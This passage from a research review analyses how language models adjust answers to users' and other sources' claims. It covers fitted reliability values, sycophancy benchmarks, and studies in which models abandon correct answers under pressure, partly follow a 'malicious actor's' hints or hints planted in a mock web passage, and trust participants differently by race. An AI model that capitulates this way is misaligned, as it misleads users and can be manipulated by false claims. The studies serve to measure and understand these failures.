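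Kawada and Kellis also divided the variation in their fitted coefficients into differences between models, differences between domains, and the interaction between the two. The interaction was the largest part for every coefficient, at 49 to 80 percent of the variation. This is evidence against the models tracking users' knowledge. If users know more about genetics than quantum mechanics, that is true whichever model they talk to, so if the models were responding to that knowledge, most of the variation should be differences between domains that all the models share.

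The percentages are only a rough guide, because decision noise affects most of these coefficients and some of the logic results are too close to 100 percent adoption to estimate well. But noise cannot reverse which source a model favors. After adjusting for prior support and competence, Llama 3.3 70B gave a software tool more weight than a user in arithmetic but less on word problems. Qwen3 8B gave the tool more weight in both.

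### Whether a track record carries over

People also disagree about how far success in one subject should raise trust in another. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested this in six models using a fictional village. Two villagers forecast the river level for twenty weeks. One was right 18 times and the other 10. Each then endorsed explanations of village events, some natural and some spiritual. For example, a recurring fever was explained either by conditions in the goat pens or by spirits of the burial ground. The models rated how likely each explanation was, from 0 to 100.

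Five models rated a natural explanation 18 to 30 points higher when the better forecaster endorsed it. For spiritual explanations, the difference was at most 6 points. For the sixth model, Llama 3.3 70B, the forecaster's record made a difference of no more than about 3 points for either kind of explanation.

The models rated spiritual explanations only 0 to 7 before anyone endorsed them, which left little room for differences at the bottom of the scale. Comparing changes in log-odds corrects for this. If the models had applied the river records directly, the better forecaster's endorsement would have multiplied the odds by nine, and the other's would have left them unchanged. Calculated from those records and its starting rating of 3.7, the predicted difference for Claude Haiku 4.5 is 22 points, but the observed difference was 0.3. For DeepSeek-V3, the predicted difference is 33 points and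 the observed difference was 5.8. Guan also told the models to answer as residents of a village where spirits exist, which raised the starting ratings to between 26 and 63. The gap between natural and spiritual explanations remained in four of the five models.

This pattern could be coherent. Knowing the river doesn't qualify someone to identify ghosts, and Guan does not count the small effect as an error. The effect on natural explanations is harder to defend, because forecasting a river hardly qualifies someone to diagnose a fever either. In GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, the forecaster's record made as much difference to explanations such as the goat pens as to new river forecasts. The models seem to treat the record as evidence of reliability about natural causes in general, which is a much wider subject than the one in which the forecaster demonstrated skill.

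Another of Guan's experiments varied the match between source and subject by attributing deliberately meaningless statements to a scientist or a spiritual leader. When the statements used New Age language, models usually rated the spiritual leader at least as credible as the scientist, whereas people rated the scientist higher. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, the spiritual leader's rating fell in every model, by up to 4.6 points on a seven-point scale. The experiment used only two statements of each kind, so the size of the effect may not generalize.

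These results mean that a researcher who wants a benchmark for r has to state the user's accuracy in the subject being tested. Telling the model that the user was right on 90 percent of earlier history questions does not establish what r should be in chemistry.

### Differences between questions

Even within one set of exam questions, the same source moves a model much further on some questions than on others. Guo and colleagues describe the shift as the sum of two terms:

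$$\Delta=\alpha_s+\eta(q,i)$$

The first term, α, is the average strength of source s. The second, η, is how susceptible question q is to a hint toward option i, and it is the same for every source.

A separate susceptibility term for each of 800 questions could fit almost any data, so Guo and colleagues tested it on answers they had not used to fit it. For each question, they withheld the responses to one source, such as the dog. They then predicted those responses from the question's susceptibility, estimated from the professor and the friend, and the dog's average strength, estimated from other questions. They measured error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed answers. With only an average shift for each source, the error was 0.057 for Qwen, 0.109 for Gemma and 0.076 for SmolLM3. Including susceptibility lowered these figures to 0.015, 0.026 and 0.027, respectively.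 Susceptibility is therefore a stable property of a question and a suggested answer, at least for a given model.

The differences are large when expressed as reliabilities. In Qwen, the shift caused by the dog had a mean of 2.40 and a standard deviation of 1.22, including counting noise. With four options, the mean implies an r of 0.79, and shifts one standard deviation below and above it imply 0.52 and 0.93. In Gemma, the range within one standard deviation of the mean is 0.39 to 0.92. Guo and colleagues report the shifts, and the reliabilities are calculated from them using the formula for r. Counting noise explains little of this variation in the middle of the confidence range. For a target that Qwen picks half the time without a hint, 500 answers per condition give noise with a standard deviation of only about 0.2.

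Beliefs about the source's knowledge cannot explain most of these differences. The questions on which the professor moved a model furthest were largely the same ones on which the dog and the friend did, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.83, even though a dog knows equally little about every question. Which questions are susceptible seems to depend mostly on the question, the suggested answer and the model.

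Guo and colleagues show one way that training could produce this pattern. They rewarded a small synthetic network for following hints, which also changed its answers without hints, by different amounts on different questions. Every source's shift is measured from the same unhinted answers, so a change in them raises or lowers the shifts for all sources together. In a network whose teacher had responded equally to hints on every question, the shifts for the two sources had a correlation of 0.80 after training. Removing the effect of the changes in unhinted answers reduced the correlation to 0.32.

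That result depends on which answers the analysis includes. When Guo and colleagues added answers with zero probability in the teacher's distribution, removing the changes raised the correlation instead. They also could not measure such changes in the real models, because they had no checkpoints from before the relevant training. The experiment shows that shared susceptibility can arise without any belief about the source, but not that it did so in Qwen or Gemma.

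Susceptibility is still useful for finding questions where a model is easy to mislead. Guo and colleagues took 425 wrong options and ranked them by how much a friend's hint had swayed Qwen, comparing only options with similar prior probabilities. They then attributed the same hints to a malicious actor. The probability of the wrong option rose by 19.1 percentage points on the most susceptible fifth, compared with 5.9 on a random selection.

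### Common and rare mistakes

Some variation between questions is rational because users make some mistakes more often than others. If many people wrongly believe B, hearing a user say "B" is weak evidence for it. A mistake that almost nobody makes is different, because a user who names that answer probably has a reason. Kawada and Kellis include this in their formula for a rational receiver. If v is the answer the user names and y is another possible answer, the user's message shifts the log-odds of v against y by

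$$L=\ln\frac{r}{1-r}-\ln\nu(v\mid y)$$

where ν(v | y) is the share of mistaken users who name v when y is right. Kawada and Kellis call the second part of the formula error surprise, and it grows as the mistake becomes rarer. With evenly spread mistakes, it equals ln(K − 1), as in the formula used so far.

The table shows its effect on a four-option question when the user is right 80 percent of the time. The last column gives the reliability a researcher would infer by wrongly assuming that mistakes are evenly spread.

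| Share of mistaken users who name this answer | Odds multiplier | L | Inferred r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 1.61 | 0.63 |
| 33% | 12 | 2.48 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 40 | 3.69 | 0.93 |

A perfectly coherent model could therefore seem to put the same user's reliability anywhere from 0.63 to 0.93, which covers most of the range found for Qwen and the dog. To produce the whole of that range, the frequent mistakes would have to be about 11 times as common as the rarer ones, which is plausible for people taking an exam.

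Error surprise is a less plausible explanation when the hints come from a dog, whose guesses shouldn't favor tempting answers. There is also some evidence against it from the size of the shifts. If Qwen treated its own likely mistakes as likely user mistakes, hints toward those options should shift it less, but the average shift was roughly constant as the target's prior probability rose from 0.1 to 0.9. Error surprise could still explain the variation if people's common mistakes differ from the model's. Researchers could test this with records of how often test-takers choose each wrong option. For wrong options with similar prior probabilities, a Bayesian's shift should fall by 0.69 each time the number of mistaken people choosing the option doubles.

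### Mistakes the model would have made itself

In arithmetic, Kawada and Kellis compared a model's most common wrong answer to each problem with other wrong numbers, matched for distance from the correct answer and for whether the last digit was correct. All nine models adopted their own mistake more often than the matched numbers, although the difference was only 6 percentage points in Qwen3 4B, which adopted nearly every number it was shown. Gemma 4 31B adopted its own mistake 65 percent of the time and the matched numbers 6 percent of the time. If a user is wrong on 20 percent of problems, Gemma would repeat the user's mistake on about 13 percent of all problems if those mistakes are the same as its own, but on about 1 percent if they resemble the matched numbers.

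Most of this difference may not involve trust. The model already assigned its own mistake a higher probability than the alternatives, and a Bayesian who starts with a higher probability for an answer is more likely to end up giving it. Depending on the model, the most common mistake was more probable than the correct answer on 77 to 96 percent of the problems, so a user who proposed that mistake was usually proposing the answer the model would have given anyway.

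After accounting for the measured prior probability of each number, Kawada and Kellis still found a premium for the model's own mistake of 0.64 to 1.48 in the log-odds of adoption, in models where adoption was not close to 100 percent. If decision noise is 1, this multiplies the odds by 1.9 to 4.4. For a user whose other claims imply an r of 0.80 on a two-option scale, the premium would raise r to between 0.88 and 0.95. (The conversion is arithmetic from the reported premium.)

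Error surprise makes this premium hard to justify. If users tend to make the same slips as the model, a Bayesian should give those slips less weight than other wrong numbers, so the premium should be negative. A positive premium would be rational only if mistaken users named the model's favorite wrong number less often than the matched ones, and 4.4 times less often at the top of the range. That seems unlikely for multiplication, since people and models both tend to forget a carry or add the wrong number.

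The models give too little weight to their earlier view in general, but they give extra weight to the particular mistake they would have made most often. This premium does not mean that they adopt their own mistakes more readily overall than a Bayesian would. Suppose a model's own mistake starts 6 units of log-odds ahead of another wrong number. A Bayesian who expected evenly spread mistakes would keep the whole lead. A model with a prior weight of 0.5 would reduce it to 3, and the largest premium would raise it only to about 4.5.

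The premium may also come partly from measurement error. Kawada and Kellis identified each model's favorite mistake by sampling answers, but they adjusted for prior support using log-probabilities. If a number is more likely to appear in the model's answers than its log-probability implies, some of its prior support will remain after the adjustment and look like a premium. A better adjustment would also include how often the number appeared in the half of the samples that the researchers did not use to select it.

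## Does one value hold across wordings and descriptions of the source?

This test keeps the question and the disputed answer fixed and changes only the user's message, whereas the earlier tests changed the question. A paraphrase, a rude tone or a request to answer with a letter instead of a sentence gives the model no information about how often the speaker is right, so it should leave r unchanged. Other changes, such as a better track record, do carry that information, and r should change accordingly. A model can fail by reacting to the first kind of change, ignoring the second, or both.

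### Stating the opposite answer and only disputing

The moral vignettes that Huang and Zhang used have only two verdicts, "wrong" and "acceptable", so a model with a single r should respond the same way to an objection and a contrary opinion, provided the user misjudges right and wrong verdicts equally often. Huang and Zhang replayed the same conversations to eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with nine lines from the user. Three lines stated the opposite verdict with varying confidence, three disputed the answer politely with varying force, two disputed it with an insult, and one agreed with the model.

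They then ranked the models by how much each line raised the rate of changed verdicts. Any two of the contrary opinions ranked the models similarly, with an average correlation of 0.82, and so did any two of the polite challenges, at 0.88. Between an opinion and a challenge, the average correlation was −0.01. (The correlations leave out GPT-6 Astra, which joined the study after Huang and Zhang had fixed their main tests.)

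| Model | Rise in changed verdicts, fairly confident opinion | Rise, hedged challenge | r from the opinion | r from the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 points | 4.7 points | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 | 0.62 | 0.83 |

Huang and Zhang report only the rises. The reliabilities are rough calculations that treat all vignettes alike and assume every model changes 5 percent of its verdicts when nobody objects.

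Someone who volunteers a verdict may have thought harder about the case than someone who only asks for a second look, which could be a good reason to trust opinions more than challenges. But this difference between users would be the same whichever model they were talking to. It could make opinions more persuasive than challenges in every model, but it could not reverse the order between GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5. Differences in the models' confidence don't explain the result either. A model that is less sure of its verdicts should give way more often to both kinds of message, which would push the correlation up. It remains unclear which feature of the messages matters, because the opinions both name a verdict and state a degree of confidence, and Huang and Zhang say that their comparison cannot separate the two.

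The split remained when every line was reworded. On 80 new vignettes, the correlations within each kind of message exceeded those between the two kinds by 0.65, compared with 0.86 in the first round. The insults ranked the models much as the polite challenges did (correlation 0.75), although they changed the models' answers least. That smaller effect is hardly a failure, since a model might reasonably consider an abusive user slightly less reliable.

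The effect of answer format is harder to excuse, since the format request comes after the user's objection and has nothing to do with it. When Huang and Zhang asked for a yes, a no or a lettered choice instead of a free reply, the effect of the hedged challenge shrank more than the effect of the opinion. Model rankings correlated at 0.78 to 0.93 across formats under an opinion, but at only 0.30 to 0.63 under a challenge. Pressure also made the models more likely to answer "no" to a yes/no question, even though "no" means opposite things in response to "Was it wrong?" and "Was it acceptable?" A reliability estimate fitted to bare challenges therefore applies only to the answer format that produced it.

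*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) compared four challenges to correct trivia answers from Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The plain challenge was "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In the others, the user claimed expertise, said that the answer was upsetting, or reported that everyone they had asked disagreed. The table gives the share of correct answers that each model replaced with a wrong one. The columns for all capitulations, calculated from the published counts, also include cases in which the model dropped its answer without settling on another.

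| Challenge | Qwen, wrong answer | Qwen, all capitulations | Llama, wrong answer | Llama, all capitulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 49.7% | 52.2% | 37.8% | 52.4% |
| Others disagree | 42.1% | 43.4% | 45.1% | 48.8% |
| Claimed expertise | 37.7% | 39.6% | 37.2% | 44.5% |
| Upset | 37.7% | 37.7% | 52.4% | 59.8% |

Aamir and Bin Adil emphasize that the plain challenge produced more wrong answers than the emotional one in Qwen and fewer in Llama, and both differences passed a correction for multiple comparisons. But Llama often responded to the plain challenge by retracting its answer without giving another. Including those cases reduces the gap between the two messages in Llama from 15 points to 7, and they did not test whether the smaller gap is reliable. Part of the reversal therefore comes from what Llama does after it abandons its original answer. The emotional message also contains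 some evidence, since it includes the words "I was sure it was something else."

The result for expertise is harder to reconcile with a single r, and it holds on both counts. A user's claim to be an expert should give an objection more weight, or the same weight if the model doesn't believe the claim. In Qwen, the claim produced clearly fewer wrong answers than bare doubt did, and in Llama it produced about as many. The experiment had no control without an objection, but each question received all four messages, so spontaneous changes of answer should affect them about equally.

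How certain the user sounds can legitimately influence a model's answer if confident people are right more often. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) varied the user's wording from "I think maybe" to "I'm certain" on moral conflicts, debate questions and comparisons between two written answers. Agreement with the user generally rose with certainty in the six models tested. But on the debate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 said "yes" less than half as often when a very certain user favored "yes" as when the user opposed it.

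Grammatical form mattered too, and commands had the most consistent effect. When Llama 4 Scout compared two answers, a mild command in favor of the first made it choose that answer about twice as often as a mild command against it. With a forceful command, the ratio was about 68. When the user put the same suggestion as a question, the ratio stayed close to 1 at every level of certainty. A smaller response to a question is reasonable, because asking whether the first answer is better commits the user to less than asserting it. With a command, the user tells the model which answer to choose without reporting on that answer's quality. A model that complies may just be following instructions, in which case no value of r describes what it is doing.

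### Labels for the source

In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, a professor's hint moved all three models further than a friend's, and a friend's moved them almost exactly as far as a dog's. The average shift after a dog's hint implies a reliability of 0.79 in Qwen 3.5 2B and 0.73 in Gemma 4 E2B.

There may be a sensible reason why the dog has the same effect as the friend. Dogs have no opinions about exam questions, so a model could take "My dog thinks the answer is (B)" as the user's own suggestion, made as a joke. The models do not always reason this way, though. In one passage of reasoning, SmolLM3 wrote, "So the user is probably not an expert, but their dog is." Even if a model did take the suggestion as the user's, 79 percent would be a high estimate of how often a joking stranger gets exam questions right.

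Larger models distinguish more sharply between labels for the source. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, took 5,000 exam questions in English and four Indian languages and chose one wrong option for each. They told four models that various sources had picked that option, and the models had to reply with a letter and no reasoning. The table shows how often each model gave up a correct answer for the wrong one.

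| Source that named the wrong option | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subject expert | 37.0% | 66.0% | 17.0% | 37.0% |
| Most people who saw the question | 12.9% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 20.4% |
| Another AI assistant | 1.3% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 18.1% |
| A student, who "guessed" | 5.4% | 14.5% | 7.4% | 34.7% |
| A source correct 20% of the time | 2.6% | 1.3% | 7.4% | 27.3% |
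| A source correct 50% of the time | 2.1% | 8.8% | 7.0% | 28.2% |
| A source correct 90% of the time | 20.3% | 58.6% | 9.6% | 25.9% |

The expert had the largest effect in every model, as it should, but the order of the other sources differed between models. Qwen followed a student's guess almost as often as an expert's choice, while Claude almost never followed another AI assistant. Ravikiran and Vohra do not report how often a model switches to the chosen option when an irrelevant sentence replaces the source, so the lowest rates may not reflect any influence from the source.

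Every row uses the same questions and the same wrong options, so the labels' effects can be compared with those of the stated percentages without measuring the model's confidence. In Gemma, "most people" had about the same effect as a source said to be right half the time. In Gemma and the three other models, the expert had a larger effect than a source said to be right 90 percent of the time. If these models believed the percentages, they took an unnamed expert to be right on more than nine questions in ten. The comparison doesn't work for Qwen, because its response does not change with the percentage.

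A weaker kind of label only marks a statement as secondhand. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a short scene, a hypothesis about it and a new piece of information introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". New information moved the models' probabilities by 16 to 29 percentage points on average, depending on the model and setup, and the secondhand wording reduced the movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of 15 setups. Jhang makes no claim about whether this reduction is large enough, because the dataset records only which way each piece of information points. In several setups, the secondhand wording also made the probability move the wrong way more often. This is a problem because doubt about a speaker should shrink a shift without reversing it, unless the speaker is worse than chance.

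Models can also respond to what a source tells them about its methods. In the village experiment described earlier, Guan kept the forecaster's record the same but had the forecaster credit it to either a measuring post or a spirit. All the models gave the better forecaster less extra influence over natural explanations when the forecaster credited a spirit. In the main version of the test, hardly any of the lost influence moved to spiritual explanations. This response is sensible, because the method behind a record of predicting the river bears on whether that success will carry over to fevers. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Qwen model, crediting intuition reduced the forecaster's influence about as much as crediting a spirit, so they may have been responding to the lack of a method that anyone could check.

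### Stated accuracy

Stating the source's accuracy as a percentage gives the sharpest test, because Bayes' rule then fixes the size of the shift. Guo and colleagues told Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B how often a predictor was right on four-option questions, using nine levels from 0 to 100 percent. As the stated accuracy rises from 5 to 95 percent, the shift in log-odds should increase by 5.89, but it increased by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Equivalently, the factor multiplying the odds should be 361 times as large at 95 percent as at 5 percent, but it was about 4.3 times as large in Qwen and 1.5 times as large in Gemma.

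Both models also moved toward the predictor's answer at 25 percent, the level of chance, and even at 0 percent. As noted earlier, either a reward for agreeing or disbelief in the stated figure could produce this remainder. The second explanation can be put into numbers. Suppose the model thinks there is a probability τ that the stated accuracy s is true, and otherwise takes the predictor to have some ordinary reliability ρ. The reliability it should use is then the average

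$$r=\tau s+(1-\tau)\rho$$

With ρ set to the value for the dog, Qwen's rise of 1.46 corresponds to a τ of about 0.32, and Gemma's rise of 0.40 to about 0.09. Guo and colleagues do not fit this model; these values are calculated from their shifts. For Qwen, even a predictor with a stated accuracy of zero would have an r of about 0.53, so the formula would still predict a positive shift.

Some disbelief is justified, because a predictor that is right 5 percent of the time on four-option questions must know most of the answers to avoid them, and a reader might suspect a mistake in the description. But it is hard to see why a model should give an ordinary claim about accuracy only a 9 percent chance of being true. The data could show whether disbelief is the explanation. If it is, lowering the stated accuracy from 5 percent to 0 should barely change the shift, because r would fall by only a twentieth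 of τ. If the model instead converts the percentage into log-odds and gives them too little weight, it should react strongly as the figure approaches 0.

The four larger models in Ravikiran and Vohra's audit differ in how much they use the percentage given for the source's accuracy. Many of the questions have ten options, so a source that is right 20 percent of the time does twice as well as chance and should multiply the odds on its answer by 2.25. At 50 percent the factor is 9, and at 90 percent it is 81. Gemma's rate of adopting the wrong option rises steeply with the percentage. Claude's stays near zero until 90 percent. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3 32B barely react to the percentage, but GPT-5.4 mostly keeps its answers, while Qwen gives up more than a quarter of them. A model's family doesn't predict how much it uses the percentage, since the small Gemma that Guo and colleagues tested hardly used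 it and the large one here used it most.

Ravikiran and Vohra warn against reading these rates as too much or too little trust. A source with a high stated accuracy is still potential evidence when it is wrong, and judging the response would require the model's confidence, which they did not measure. If GPT-5.4 was nearly certain of the answers it kept, it was correct to keep them. But its accuracy without any cue was only 46 percent, so a calibrated model would presumably have held many answers with less than 90 percent confidence, and a 90 percent source should have overturned most of those. Underreaction is therefore more likely, though the analysis covers only answers that were right to begin with, which tend to be the more confident ones. The flat response of Qwen3 32B can be judged without knowing its confidence, because it was given the same questions in all three conditions and a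 Bayesian who believed the figures would have switched more often at 90 percent than at 20.

### Sources that intend to mislead

Guo and colleagues also attributed the hint to "A malicious actor trying to mislead you". If the actor always names a wrong option, the shift should be strongly negative. The average shift was about +0.44 in both Qwen and Gemma, which corresponds to an r of 0.34. The models treated the malicious actor as much less reliable than the dog, but still as better than a guess. Both models moved away from an option when a professor ruled it out, so a general inability to do so doesn't explain this result.

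Partial disbelief could also produce this number. If the model accepted the description with probability τ and otherwise treated the actor like the dog, τ would be about 0.57 in Qwen and 0.53 in Gemma. But the same models seemed to accept a stated percentage with probability only 0.32 and 0.09. A single τ for everything prompts say about sources cannot fit both results, so for partial disbelief to explain them, the models would have to accept a claim that a source is malicious much more readily than a claim about how accurate it is.

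The average also combines different responses. In some of the reasoning that Guo and colleagues examined, the model rejected the suggestion because of the stated intent, while in other cases it treated the suggestion as an instruction. The effect also correlated with the questions' susceptibility to ordinary hints (0.48 in Qwen and 0.55 in Gemma). So an r of 0.34 looks more like a mixture of distrust and obedience than a degree of trust that the models apply consistently across questions.

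Guo and colleagues placed a hint attributed to a professor or a dog inside a mock web passage and, in some prompts, explicitly warned the model not to trust it. The warning reduced the shift by about 1 to 2 units of log-odds (dividing the odds by about 3 to 7), but the shift remained well above zero.

### What the calculator showed

In Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic trials, models adopted a number more often when the user said a calculator had shown it than when the user only said they believed it. The median difference across nine models was 17.6 percentage points. This difference is not necessarily a failure, even though both messages come from the same user and neither shows any working.

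But the second message reports a different source. Suppose people are right 80 percent of the time when they work out a sum themselves and 98 percent of the time when they copy it from a calculator, where the only errors are typing mistakes. Their odds of being right are then 4 to 1 and 49 to 1, so the mention of a calculator should add 2.5 to the log-odds. Even if one in ten people who mention a calculator never used one, the group would still be right 96 percent of the time, so giving both messages the same weight would discard good evidence.

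Whether 17.6 points is the right amount depends on where the model starts. If we treat adoption rates as probabilities, a rise from 50 to 67.6 percent doubles the odds, while a rise from 80 to 97.6 percent multiplies them by ten, close to the factor of 12 in the example. The premium should also shrink where calculators help less. For example, the likely mistake in a word problem is in setting up the sum, which a calculator won't catch. The preferences for software tools described earlier fit this expectation in Llama 3.3 70B but not in Qwen3 8B.

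Kawada and Kellis are more concerned about who can claim the extra trust a model gives to a calculator's answer. They distinguish between a source that the text only claims and one verified by something outside the text, such as a cryptographic code attached to the tool's output. If someone else can type exactly what an honest user with a calculator would type, the model cannot tell the two apart from the text alone, so it gives both the same extra trust. For a Bayesian, that is acceptable as long as most such claims are honest. It is not acceptable when most people who mention a calculator want the model to accept a wrong number, because their answers lack the accuracy that justified the extra trust.

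### The user and a third party

*BASIL* varies only whose opinion appears in the prompt, to separate sycophancy from an ordinary response to opinions. The model reads some evidence about an outcome and then gives the outcome's probability. The outcomes are how a conversation will end, whether an action is moral, and whether a behavior is acceptable in a particular country. In the abstract condition, the prompt contains no opinion. In the third-party condition, a person with a common first name believes that the outcome will occur, and in the user condition "I" replaces the name. *BASIL* counts only the extra change in probability between the third-party and user conditions as sycophancy.

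| Model | Log-odds shift, third party | Log-odds shift, user | r, third party | r, user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Both shifts in the table are measured from the abstract condition. *BASIL* does not report the reliabilities, which are conversions made with the two-option formula. Every model shifted more when the opinion came from the user than when it came from a third party. In the two Llama models, the third party's opinion had almost no effect, so practically all of the response to the user counts as sycophancy. In GPT-4o mini, the third party's opinion produced most of the shift that the user's did.

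Converting the shifts to r shows how little trust in the user they require. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded as if the user were right 54 percent of the time (r = 0.54), and only Llama 3.2 1B went above 66 percent. Llama 3.2 1B's result also depended on the method, since its shift fell from 1.16 to 0.51, or an r of 0.62, when it gave five estimates for each case instead of one. In a small test on Llama 3.2 3B, stronger wording raised the r for the user, as expected, from 0.63 with "believe" to 0.75 with "pretty sure".

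The third-party control may not fully isolate the wish to please. *BASIL* itself points out that a user who mentions only Emma's opinion may seem to share it. A sycophantic model would then already shift toward that opinion in the third-party condition, and the difference between the conditions would understate sycophancy. A second problem could make the difference overstate sycophancy. Emma is a random name with no stated connection to the case, while the user brought the case up and may know more about it than the prompt contains. A model could trust the user more for that reason alone, and *BASIL* would count the extra trust as sycophancy. To fix both problems, an experimenter could give Emma and the user the same track record and have the user say, when reporting Emma's opinion, that they have no view of their own.

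*BASIL* also measures how far the model's final probability lies from the one Bayes' rule gives, using the model's own prior and its own estimates of how probable the evidence is if the outcome does or doesn't occur. This calculation leaves out the user's opinion, which amounts to treating it as uninformative (r = 0.5), so a model that correctly trusted a well-informed user would score worse. *BASIL* finds that the opinion generally increased the error when the model had already overreacted to the evidence and reduced it when the model had underreacted. It does not count the reduction as better reasoning, because the opinion only happened to offset another mistake.

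### Asking the model for the number

A researcher can ask the model for r directly instead of inferring it from changed answers. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, using a game in which the model had to work out whether a chip came from an urn of mostly red chips or one of mostly blue chips. The model saw one chip, and another participant drew a second and reported its color. Before combining the evidence, the model stated how reliable it took the participant to be. The reports were true 80 percent of the time, but the model was not told this. Because there were only two colors, a report with a reliability of 0.5 gives no information about the chip's color.

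Across ten setups of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, many sessions gave exactly 0.5, at most 1.4 percent fell between 0.5 and 0.6, and the rest were higher, so the answers did not look like a graded estimate. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose 0.5 in 73 percent of sessions, and Claude Opus 5 never did. GPT-5.6 Terra mostly alternated between 0.5 and complete trust. The models often explained a 0.5 by the lack of any track record, but they gave the same explanation for much higher numbers. An average over sessions, or an r fitted to many conversations at once, can therefore be a value that the model almost never gives.

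Irrelevant descriptions changed these numbers. Calling the participant left-handed or tall made models more likely to answer 0.5, and race had a larger effect in some models. GPT-5.6 Luna with high reasoning effort gave that answer 46 percent of the time for participants described as Black and 9 percent of the time for those described as white. Its answers above 0.5 averaged slightly higher for Black participants (0.85) than for white participants (0.81), but its average over all sessions was lower for Black participants (0.69) than for white participants (0.78). The reports were the same for every description, so one reliability value should have applied to all of them.

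A mild warning had a similar effect. When Arnold and colleagues told Luna, at low effort, that the participant's reports "are not always accurate", its estimates above 0.5 fell only from 0.83 to 0.77. But the share of sessions in which it answered 0.5 rose from 34 to 72 percent for Black participants and from 13 to 37 percent for white ones. The warning is true of anyone who is right 80 percent of the time, and it gives no reason to ignore them. Telling the model to treat the description as irrelevant also backfired, because it then answered 0.5 for most participants, including those with no description.

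Evidence worked better than instructions. In a longer version of the game, the model played twelve rounds with the same participant, received a score for its reliability estimates, and learned after each round whether the report had been true. Luna's average estimate rose from 0.51 to 0.76, close to the true value of 0.80, and it rose in nearly the same way for Black and white participants with identical records.

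A stated number like this may differ from the reliability implied by the model's changes of answer. Arnold and colleagues assume that the model's final belief uses the number it has just given, and their prompt leads it through that calculation step by step. In an ordinary chat nobody asks for the number, and the model may respond to an objection without forming one. Researchers could check by asking for the user's reliability in one copy of a conversation and fitting r to the model's changes of answer in another. If the stated number is 0.5 but the fitted r is 0.8, something other than the stated trust is affecting the model's answers.

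## Testing the value on agreement, denial and repetition

A reliability estimated from how a model responds to disagreement can be tested on the user's other messages. If the model treats its user as right 80 percent of the time, that figure should also determine how much its confidence in an answer changes when the user agrees, rules out an option or repeats a claim.

### Agreement

On a two-option question, Bayesian updating adds ln(r/(1 − r)) to the log-odds of the model's answer when the user agrees and subtracts the same amount when the user disagrees. With r = 0.80, a model that is 75 percent confident in its answer should become 92 percent confident if the user agrees and 43 percent confident if the user disagrees.

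Kumaran and colleagues tested both supporting and opposing advice from their fictional adviser. In each trial, they divided the model's change in confidence by the change that Bayes' rule gives for the adviser's stated accuracy. When Gemma 3 12B could not see its first answer, this ratio averaged 2.58 for opposing advice and 1.095 for supporting advice. On average, the model's final confidence in its first choice was 30 percentage points below the Bayesian value after opposing advice and 5 points above it after supporting advice. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o also gave opposing advice too much weight.

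The table applies these averages to an answer the model holds with 75 percent confidence and an adviser whose stated accuracy is 70 percent. The reliabilities come from the two-option formula because Kumaran and colleagues report only the ratios.

| | Adviser agrees | Adviser opposes |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian change in confidence | +12.5 points | −18.8 points |
| Average ratio | 1.095 | 2.58 |
| Resulting change | +13.7 points | −48.4 points |
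| Final confidence in the first answer | 88.7% | 26.6% |
| Implied reliability | 0.72 | 0.89 |

The same adviser therefore seems to be right 72 percent of the time when it agrees and 89 percent of the time when it disagrees. These figures are only illustrative, because the ratios are averages over many levels of confidence and accuracy, and the ratio for opposing advice cannot hold at all of them. If the stated accuracy were 80 percent, the Bayesian drop from 75 percent confidence would be 32 points, and 2.58 times that is more than 75 points, so the ratio must be lower when the adviser is described as highly accurate.

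Ratios of percentage points also exaggerate the asymmetry. If a coherent model assigned the adviser a reliability of 0.89 for both agreement and opposition, its confidence would rise from 75 to 96 percent after agreement. That is only 1.7 times the Bayesian rise, although its drop after opposition would be 2.58 times the Bayesian drop. Unequal ratios therefore don't show incoherence by themselves. The evidence for incoherence is that the model in the example reaches 89 percent after agreement instead of 96.

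That gap nearly disappears when the model starts out confident. From 95 percent, agreement should raise confidence to 98.0 percent if r is 0.72 and to 99.4 percent if r is 0.89, and no available calibration is accurate enough to tell these apart. Kumaran and colleagues had this problem when the model could see its first answer, because its confidence after supporting advice was mostly above 90 percent. They could still measure its response to opposing advice. After they subtracted the boost from seeing the answer, the model's confidence fell 2.0 times as much as Bayesian updating would predict.

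Calibration error is a more serious rival explanation for the asymmetry. The constant that Kumaran and colleagues used to rescale the model's scores cannot create the asymmetry, because it shrinks the log-odds shifts in both directions by the same factor, but an error that varies with confidence could. In the example, if the model's true starting confidence were 63 percent instead of 75, the two shifts would be equal and r would be 0.82 in both directions. That 12-point error at one level of confidence is possible, since the calibration error averaged 9 points.

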